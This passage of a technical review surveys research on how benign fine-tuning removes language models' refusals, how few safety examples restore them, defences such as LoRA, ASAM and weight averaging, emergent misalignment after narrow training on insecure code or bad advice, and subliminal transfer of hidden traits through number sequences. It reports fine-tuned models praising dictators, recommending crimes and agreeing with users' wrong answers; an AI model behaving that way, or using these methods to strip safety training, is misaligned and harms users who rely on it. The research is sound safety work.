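By the last row, the prediction is more than 160 times too small. Low curvature at the start shows that the first small change will do little harm, but it is almost no help in predicting how large a change will cause the collapse. Safety training that makes refusals more confident will lower the curvature even if the same weight change can still remove those refusals.

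The sharpening may be a result of the lost refusals rather than their cause. Guo and colleagues estimated the Fisher matrix from the gradients of fixed refusal texts rather than from answers sampled from the model. The size of such a gradient is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the chance of refusal, so its square grows about 770 times when p falls from 98.2% to 50%. Any model that has become less likely to refuse might therefore show an elevenfold rise. The concentration of the sharpening in the last layer still needs an explanation.

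Guo and colleagues believe that harmless fine-tuning leaves the model's recognition of harmful requests intact but disrupts the late step that turns recognition into a refusal. They read out which words each layer favoured for the start of the answer. In the fine-tuned model, support for refusing still grew through the middle and late layers, but support for complying rose earlier and reached a higher level.

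They then copied activations from the safety-trained model into the fine-tuned one. Copying the last layer's output restored 96.9% of the refusal margin. A high figure is expected there, because only a normalisation step and the conversion to word probabilities follow the last layer, so its output contains nearly everything that determines the first word. The results for earlier layers are better evidence. Copying their outputs restored less of the margin, which means that the fine-tuned late layers shifted some of the safe model's activations back towards compliance.

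### Where the explanations conflict

According to both *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* and Guo and colleagues, safety depends on relatively few directions, but they disagree about when those directions become sharp. In the quartic theory, the curvature is already high in the safety-trained model, and later changes in curvature affect only constant factors and smaller terms. Guo and colleagues found that the curvature was low in the safety-trained model and rose greatly soon afterwards.

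The two accounts are partly compatible, because curvature can be low overall and still lie mostly in a few directions. In Guo and colleagues' starting model, the strongest direction in each block accounted for 49% of the measured curvature for safety and 27% for science questions. But if the curvature changes elevenfold within 25 steps, an overlap score based on its starting value will underestimate the damage. The score could also rank data sets wrongly if they sharpen different layers.

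The accounts also imply different remedies. If the path bends into fixed sensitive directions, a developer should keep the weights from moving along them. If late layers change how the model acts on a harmful request, a developer should protect those layers or repair them after fine-tuning.

Keeping the weights out of sensitive directions may also limit what a model learns. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) studied five Llama and Qwen models with up to 7 billion parameters. They found the dominant directions of the weight change from safety training, then trained the models on mathematics problems with 20% replaced by harmful examples. Removing the part of the new change that lay in the dominant directions reduced harmfulness no faster than removing random directions, and it reduced mathematical ability more. In separate runs, keeping only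 the part of the update in these directions improved mathematical ability, or increased harmful behaviour, more than keeping a random projection of equal size. Any change in these directions seems to have a strong effect.

Ponkshe and colleagues derived their directions from weight changes rather than from a Fisher matrix, so they did not directly test the first condition of the quartic theory. Safety could have sharp curvature in a few directions that useful abilities also depend on. The theory could then be right about the damage, and blocking those directions would still reduce what the model can learn.

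### How a few examples restore refusals

Refusals return about as easily as they disappear. Guo and colleagues found that ten safety examples brought the attack success rate back to 0% after training on 100 harmless examples, and that 50 safety examples were enough after training on 5,000 harmless ones. Starting each answer with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" requires no training, and it cut the attack success rate from 85.7% to 34.9% in the Llama model with 256 extra safety examples and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the one with 10,000.

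A fixed phrase contains no information about which requests are dangerous, so this result supports the view that the model still recognises them. It also fits the earlier finding that safety training mainly affects the first few words of an answer.

The original small-change argument explains the speed of the recovery. A model that has lost its refusals is no longer at an optimum for safety. The slope of a refusal's log-probability with respect to the margin is 1 − p, which is 0.0003 at a margin of 8 and 0.98 at a margin of −4. A refusal example therefore produces a gradient about 2,900 times as large in the damaged model as in the original, so a small update brings a first-order gain. Similar requests probably share much of the same late computation, so training on a few examples can restore refusals for many other requests.

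The repair did not restore general knowledge. The Llama model with 256 extra safety examples had dropped from 66.5% to 30.6% on MMLU after training on 5,000 harmless examples, and repairing it with 50 safety examples raised its score only to 32.7%. The repair after full fine-tuning also lowered accuracy on BoolQ, a yes-or-no reading test, by 11 and 13 points in the versions of Llama and Qwen with 10,000 extra safety examples. A model that scores perfectly against attacks could also be refusing harmless requests, so developers should test those as well.

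Mixing safety examples into the harmless data has worked less well than training on them last. When Qi and colleagues added 250 to 1,000 safety examples to Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmful answers fell from 31.8% to between 20% and 22%, still about four times the rate before fine-tuning. Adding more examples did not clearly help. Guo and colleagues used different models and tests, but timing may matter too, since safety examples that come last don't compete with gradients from the harmless data.

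### Defences and their limits

Filtering the training data does little to prevent this. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) points out that toxicity detectors can remove openly harmful examples but miss harmless ones that weaken safety.

The simplest defence is to make a smaller change. Kim and colleagues argue that poor training settings cause much of the damage. By adjusting the learning rate, batch size and number of steps, they reduced Llama 2's attack success rate after training on Dolly from 16.0% to 4.6%, at similar usefulness. They then kept a running average of the weights:

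average ← η × average + (1 − η) × current weights

The average starts from the safety-trained model. With η = 0.99, it trails about 99 steps behind the current weights if they move in a straight line at a steady speed, so it changes less and more smoothly than they do. It lowered the attack success rate to about 2.7% without any safety data. The researchers measured these rates by searching for refusal phrases, which is a rough test.

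Guo and colleagues compared two other ways to limit the damage, LoRA and adaptive sharpness-aware minimisation (ASAM). ASAM computes each gradient after a small move that makes the loss worse, which steers training towards flatter regions. The table shows attack success rates for the models with 10,000 extra safety examples, all of which started at zero:

| Model | Harmless examples | Ordinary training | ASAM | LoRA |
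|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100 | 59.6% | 42.1% | 11.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5,000 | 67.6% | 49.4% | 31.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100 | 67.5% | 24.5% | 2.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5,000 | 57.6% | 34.2% | 16.7% |

LoRA and ASAM both helped, LoRA much more, but the protection weakened as training continued. LoRA also left MMLU scores nearly unchanged, so it probably changed the models less overall. A fair comparison would have to show that the models learned as much from the examples with LoRA as without it.

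Projections have a related weakness, because one computed only at the start of training will gradually stop protecting safety if the gradient changes direction. A single projection in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* similarly failed to protect factual recall. *ASCENT* re-estimates its directions for this reason. *RefusalGuard* instead tries to preserve the internal structure that produces refusals. During training on mathematics, it kept models much safer than ordinary LoRA did, with competitive mathematics scores.

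Most defences that add a safety term to the training loss limit the average decline in safety. That average can stay low even if the model stops refusing requests about one subject, such as malware. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) therefore limits how often safety gets worse. It reports fewer safety regressions and better performance on the new task than standard methods that weight or constrain the safety loss.

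Harmless training can also do little or no damage to safety. In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics or code, with a KL penalty and rewards that a program could check. Across five sets of harmful requests, the share of harmful answers fell by an average of 3.2 percentage points. In two models that had learned mathematics by supervised fine-tuning, it rose by 24.8 points. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the supervised models had 32 billion parameters while most of the others had 7 billion, and some of the reinforcement learning runs started from models without safety training, which had less safety to lose.

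Cho and colleagues also prove that the optimal policy is exactly as safe as the original model if safety and correctness are independent among the original model's answers to a prompt. Otherwise, the share of safe answers can change by at most the root-mean-square value of π/π_ref − 1. This bound is loose, since it allows the share to change by 80 percentage points when training raises correct answers from 50% to 90%.

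The theorem also treats each prompt separately. A harmful request earns no mathematics reward, so the optimal policy for it is the original one, however much the model changes on mathematics. But a real model uses the same weights for harmful requests and mathematics, and harmless fine-tuning weakens safety training by changing those shared weights. The experiments are therefore much better evidence for this defence than the proof.

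## Narrow fine-tuning that changes behaviour broadly

The main side effect of harmless fine-tuning is that a model complies with harmful requests it used to refuse. Fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can also make a model give malicious answers to ordinary questions. The training loss measures only the narrow behaviour, so a developer who monitors only the loss can easily miss these broader changes.

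### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers coding requests with insecure code and does not mention the flaws. When they asked the model about unrelated subjects, it sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes. They called this emergent misalignment.

The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the original figures as 20% on eight questions and 6% on 48 that the researchers had preregistered. The 6% is the fairer estimate because, as *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out, the researchers picked the eight questions afterwards for their interesting answers. In both cases a second model judged the answers, and incoherent ones did not count.

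In one control, models fine-tuned on secure code did not become misaligned. In another, Betley and colleagues kept the insecure code but had the user request it for a security course, and the misalignment largely disappeared. The insecure code alone therefore can't be the cause, and the intent it implies seems to matter.

Later work found the same spread after fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice, recommendations of extreme sports and even unpopular tastes in art and music. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, 2026) also found it after reinforcement learning on reasoning models. Refusal tests can miss it. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) found no strong signal on StrongReject, because its misaligned models gave harmful answers to harmless questions without becoming much more willing to answer harmful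 ones.

### How far it spreads

Schreiber and Goldstein ran the largest replication attempt. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models, with 4 to 671 billion parameters, on secure and on insecure code. They scored how each model completed 240 neutral sentences, such as one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. GPT-4o became misaligned again. Among the open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became misaligned in both runs, and three others did in one of the two. Larger models were more susceptible, with a correlation of 0.67 between size and the effect.

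In a second experiment, fine-tuning on bad medical advice made all 12 models score worse. This is weaker evidence of a broad change in behaviour than it looks, because many of the test sentences concern harm and safety, which reckless medical advice directly involves.

Nadaf could not reproduce the control on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. After training on insecure code, 1.8% to 5.2% of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the same code with an educational purpose. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) nevertheless describes the effect as robust across model families and sizes. That is probably fair for harmful advice, but the evidence for insecure code from smaller models is weak.

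The spread is also uneven in a partly predictable way. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) measured how far 822 real user prompts lay from the average training prompt in the model's activations before fine-tuning. Closer prompts tended to get more harmful answers after fine-tuning, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 combinations of model and data. Rewriting the training examples in a different format, such as turning medical advice into code, cut misalignment by 52.5% on average. Developers should therefore test prompts that resemble the training prompts in form, even if the topic differs.

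### A rank-one change and an abrupt turn

Edward Turner and colleagues showed in 2025 that a single rank-one LoRA adapter can cause emergent misalignment. Changing the weights in very few directions is therefore enough, but the result does not show that a small change is enough. LoRA multiplies its update by a scaling factor divided by the rank, so a rank-one update can still be large. When Rao and colleagues repeated the experiment, that multiplier was 256 for the rank-one adapter and 2 for a rank-32 adapter.

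Turner and colleagues also reported that the adapter's weights abruptly changed direction during training as misalignment appeared. Rao and colleagues looked for this turn in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which they trained on risky financial advice. At each step they compared the direction to the weights five steps earlier with the direction to the weights five steps later. The cosine between the two is −1 on a straight path and +1 if the path doubles back. They found one spike, near step 200, but it did not coincide with the rise in misaligned answers. In later rounds of training, the cosine had many peaks and troughs whether the model was getting better or worse, so the turn was not a useful warning of misalignment.

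Misaligned answers can appear suddenly even if the underlying change is smooth, for the same reason that refusals can vanish suddenly. Nadaf therefore measured a margin, the log-probability of prepared misaligned answers minus that of aligned ones. The first training step on insecure code raised this margin, and raised it slightly more than a first step on the same code with an educational purpose did. Across prompts, the first step's effect on the margin correlated with the later change at 0.77 to 0.80, up to step 375.

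So the spread seems to begin as a first-order effect, long before it is visible in the answers. But the first step is not a good warning sign either. Relative to its length, a first step on harmless chat raised the margin even more than one on insecure code, and the measure mostly predicts which prompts are easy to move by any training.

### Why the broad solution can need a smaller change

The cause of the spread is still in dispute. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* lists three kinds of explanation: a malicious persona already present in the model, the intent that the data imply, and the training process itself.

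Nadaf has good evidence for the first. He found a set of directions in the model before fine-tuning that separate a reckless speaker from a careful one. When he added them to the model's activations, up to 45.4% of its answers were misaligned. Li and colleagues object that there is no single direction for misalignment. In one Olmo model, the directions from medical advice and insecure code were nearly orthogonal, with a cosine of about −0.04, and removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model made it worse. Both can be right, because the models in which Nadaf found a shared direction had all been fine-tuned on advice.

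The explanation that matters most for small changes concerns the training process. Anna Soligo and colleagues compared models that misbehave everywhere (the broad solution) with models trained to misbehave only within the narrow subject. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that Soligo's team found the broad solution much easier to reach, as measured by efficiency and stability. It is more efficient in that it reaches the same training loss with a smaller change to the weights.

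A small example shows what follows. Suppose bad medical advice has a strength of 2x + y, where x is a change that makes the model reckless on every subject and y is one that affects medicine alone. Training aims for a strength of 2. The model can get there with x = 1 or with y = 2, and a penalty on the squared size of the change charges four times as much for the second. Now let training minimise

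½(2x + y − 2)² + ½λ(x² + y²) + ½κx²

where λ penalises the size of the change and κ penalises only changes in behaviour outside medicine:

| Penalties | Reckless everywhere, x | Medicine only, y | Strength of medical advice | Size of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.1, κ = 0 | 0.78 | 0.39 | 1.96 | 0.88 |
| λ = 5, κ = 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| λ = 0.1, κ = 10 | 0.03 | 1.75 | 1.82 | 1.76 |

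Raising λ halves the spread but also halves the medical behaviour, because x stays twice as large as y. Raising κ is safer in this case, even though the weights have to move twice as far, because it nearly removes the spread and keeps most of the medical behaviour.

Weight decay similarly favours efficient solutions in grokking. The broad solution also seems hard to avoid by accident. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, hoping some would lead to a narrower solution. None gave clearly better alignment at a similar or lower training loss.

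Changing the data can make the narrow solution easier to learn. *flamingos among other things reduce emergent misalignment* describes training models on bad chat answers with strange system prompts. The resulting models misbehaved mostly on the subject of the training data or when the strange prompt was present. In the example, such a prompt would give the model an easy feature to attach the behaviour to, which would increase the effect of y.

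### The subliminal-learning theorem

In subliminal learning, the experiment with cats and number sequences, the training data look innocent, unlike the data that lead to emergent misalignment, which have something wrong in them. Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered subliminal learning in 2025 and proved a theorem about why it can happen. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) restates the theorem's core in a simple form.

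Let a student start at some setting of the weights, and let the teacher differ from it by a small change Δ.

1. On any set of inputs, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about JΔ, where J is the matrix of the outputs' slopes with respect to the weights.
2. The student trains to reduce half the squared difference between the outputs. The gradient of that loss at the start is −JᵀJΔ.
3. One gradient step with learning rate η therefore moves the student by ηJᵀJΔ.
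4. The inner product of this step with the teacher's change is ΔᵀηJᵀJΔ, which equals η‖JΔ‖².

A square cannot be negative, so the step never points away from the teacher. It points partly towards the teacher unless Δ has no first-order effect on these outputs. This holds even if the inputs and outputs are unrelated to what the teacher learned.

If the teacher took a single gradient step with learning rate η_T, then Δ is −η_T times the gradient of the teacher's loss. The student's step lowers that loss by (η/η_T)‖JΔ‖². The student therefore gets better at the teacher's task without seeing any of its data, and the improvement is proportional to the size of the student's step.

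The shared starting point is essential. A student that starts elsewhere has different slopes, so its step multiplies two different matrices. The product is then no longer a square, and the step may point in any direction.

The theorem's guarantee covers only the loss that the teacher trained on, so other properties of the student can move in the opposite direction from the teacher's. For example, a teacher and student might each have two weights, a and b, that start at zero. The teacher learns a trait by raising a to 0.1, and its output on number sequences is a + 2b. A student that trains on this output until it matches exactly ends at a = 0.02 and b = 0.04, so it acquires only a fifth of the trait. Another property, a − b, rises by 0.1 in the teacher but falls by 0.02 in the student.

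It also covers only the first step. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) derives a similar result for networks whose outputs share all but the last layer. It finds that the exact guarantee breaks down over many steps as the weights drift, although part of the alignment remains.

### Tests of the theorem

Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested whether the gradient alignment persists. Their small network had ten outputs for handwritten digits and three spare outputs. They trained the teacher on digits using only the first ten outputs. A student with the same starting weights then learned to match the teacher's three spare outputs on images of random noise. The student classified real digits with an average accuracy of 55% over 100 runs, compared with 10% for guessing.

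Training the student to match the spare outputs also improved digit recognition on 78% of steps, but only slightly, as the average cosine between the two gradients was 0.0075. When Kitkana and Arora removed the part of each step that improved digit recognition, accuracy dropped to 10.1%, though the student matched the spare outputs as well as before. This small alignment accounted for nearly all of the transfer because it kept the same sign over most of the run.

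Another experiment added a KL penalty that kept the spare outputs close to their starting values early in training and then faded to zero. Accuracy still reached 49%. The penalty slowed the transfer without changing its direction, and the student caught up when the penalty weakened.

Transfer depends on how much the teacher's outputs reveal. Zhang and Chen trained a teacher to confuse trousers with sandals in pictures of clothes, then trained students to match only the teacher's outputs on digits. A narrow, fully connected student picked up about 41% of the teacher's confusion, while small convolutional networks picked up almost none. In separate tests with spare outputs, the student improved as the teacher moved further from its starting point, then got worse once the move was too large for the linear approximation.

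### Number sequences and language models

In the main experiment with number sequences, a system prompt gave the teacher a preference for an animal, and the student was a copy of the same model without that prompt. Cloud and colleagues discarded every teacher answer that contained anything but numbers. The preference still passed to the student reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and for a few animals in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The researchers also found that misalignment can pass between models this way.

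The evidence from open models suggests that the effect is fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied the rank of the adapter in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. When the teacher preferred wolves, the student mentioned wolves in 1% of answers at rank 2, 50% at rank 32 and 10% at rank 512, compared with 9% before training. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also mostly disappeared at rank 32, falling to 13% of answers, when they left out the system prompt used in training.

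Limiting how much fine-tuning changes the model can therefore encourage the hidden trait, as in the example of broad and narrow solutions, though a very tight limit prevents it. Calling the effect an artifact still seems too dismissive, because LoRA is a common way to fine-tune models. Also, when Feng and colleagues trained every weight, their student models became somewhat more favourable to Catholicism, although they learned from ordinary answers rather than numbers.

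*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) notes that shuffling the numbers destroys the signal, as does paraphrasing in other data sets. This fits the theorem, since the signal consists of details that only a model with the same weights would turn back into the trait.

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that the teacher's system prompt acts much like a steering vector, and that the student acquires a similar vector. Undoing the student's change along that one direction removed more than half of the trait. A preference for an animal did not transfer if that animal's vector could not steer the original model.

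Surprisingly, plain gradient descent, the method the theorem describes, did not produce subliminal learning in these language models. A few weights had such large gradients that they dominated each step. Adam rescales the step for each weight, which allowed the small, consistent signal to affect training. This does not contradict the theorem, which shows that the student does not move away from the teacher, not that it moves noticeably closer.

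### Attempts to prevent the spread

In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues tried to keep what a model learns from narrow training while preventing broader changes in its behaviour. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice, as a stand-in for a behaviour that is useful in only one setting, and limited themselves to about 300 examples of good answers on other subjects.

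Mixing those examples into the training data taught the model the examples themselves but slightly reduced its general alignment. Giving them more weight improved alignment, but the model then learned less of the medical behaviour. A KL penalty that kept the model's answers to the 300 prompts close to the original ones gave a better trade-off, as did DPO on pairs of good and bad answers. Every method lost some of the medical behaviour, though longer training with the KL penalty reduced the loss.

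This penalty works like κ in the example because it measures behaviour outside the narrow subject. A KL penalty on the training outputs, like the one Kitkana and Arora tried, does not have this effect.

In a second experiment, Azarbal and colleagues trained a small Gemma model on greatest common divisor problems. Whenever a user in the data proposed an answer, it was correct and the assistant agreed. The model got better at arithmetic, including a related operation missing from the data, but also began to agree with wrong answers about mathematics, capital cities and medicine. To prevent this, the researchers used examples of the assistant correcting users about capitals. Removing the part of each training step that affected those examples gave the best balance of skill and honesty, but the margins of error were wide because each method had only six runs. The examples mostly protected similar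 subjects, so a developer has to guess in advance which subjects the unwanted agreement will spread to.

Stopping early is simpler. In Schreiber and Goldstein's runs on insecure code, models usually learned the task before they became measurably misaligned. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the task by step 8 of 40, and its alignment fell sharply after that. Across the seven runs with misalignment, the last safe checkpoint retained 93% of the task on average and 75% in the worst case. A checkpoint counted as safe if a test on 720 completions found no significant decline in alignment. The test could have missed a small decline, and Nadaf's margins suggest there probably was one.

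Schreiber and Goldstein had no access to GPT-4o's checkpoints, so they cut the learning rate to 3% of the default. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance. Neither lowering the learning rate nor selecting a checkpoint works in every case. After training on medical data, for example, no checkpoint retained 90% of the task performance without a decline in alignment.

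Nadaf's most effective intervention removed the reckless-speaker directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, but this intervention also had the worst side effect, because the model no longer learned the narrow behaviour at all. Removing the same directions from the weight gradients changed nothing. A third method stopped the weights from moving in the directions they had taken in earlier misaligned models. It reduced misaligned answers only from 22.6% to 20.9%, and made the model much worse at portraying a bad character on request.

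Inoculation prompting changes the training data by adding an instruction that makes the bad behaviour unsurprising. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a reduction from about 20% to 3% in GPT-4.1-mini, but the right prompt can bring much of the behaviour back.

Rao and colleagues quickly repaired a misaligned model by training it on safe financial advice, but the speed of the repair depended largely on the length of the answers. With safe answers much longer than the risky ones, 40 examples were enough to lower the rate of misaligned answers, and the model stayed aligned through another round of training on risky advice. When they made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and risky advice could misalign the repaired model again.
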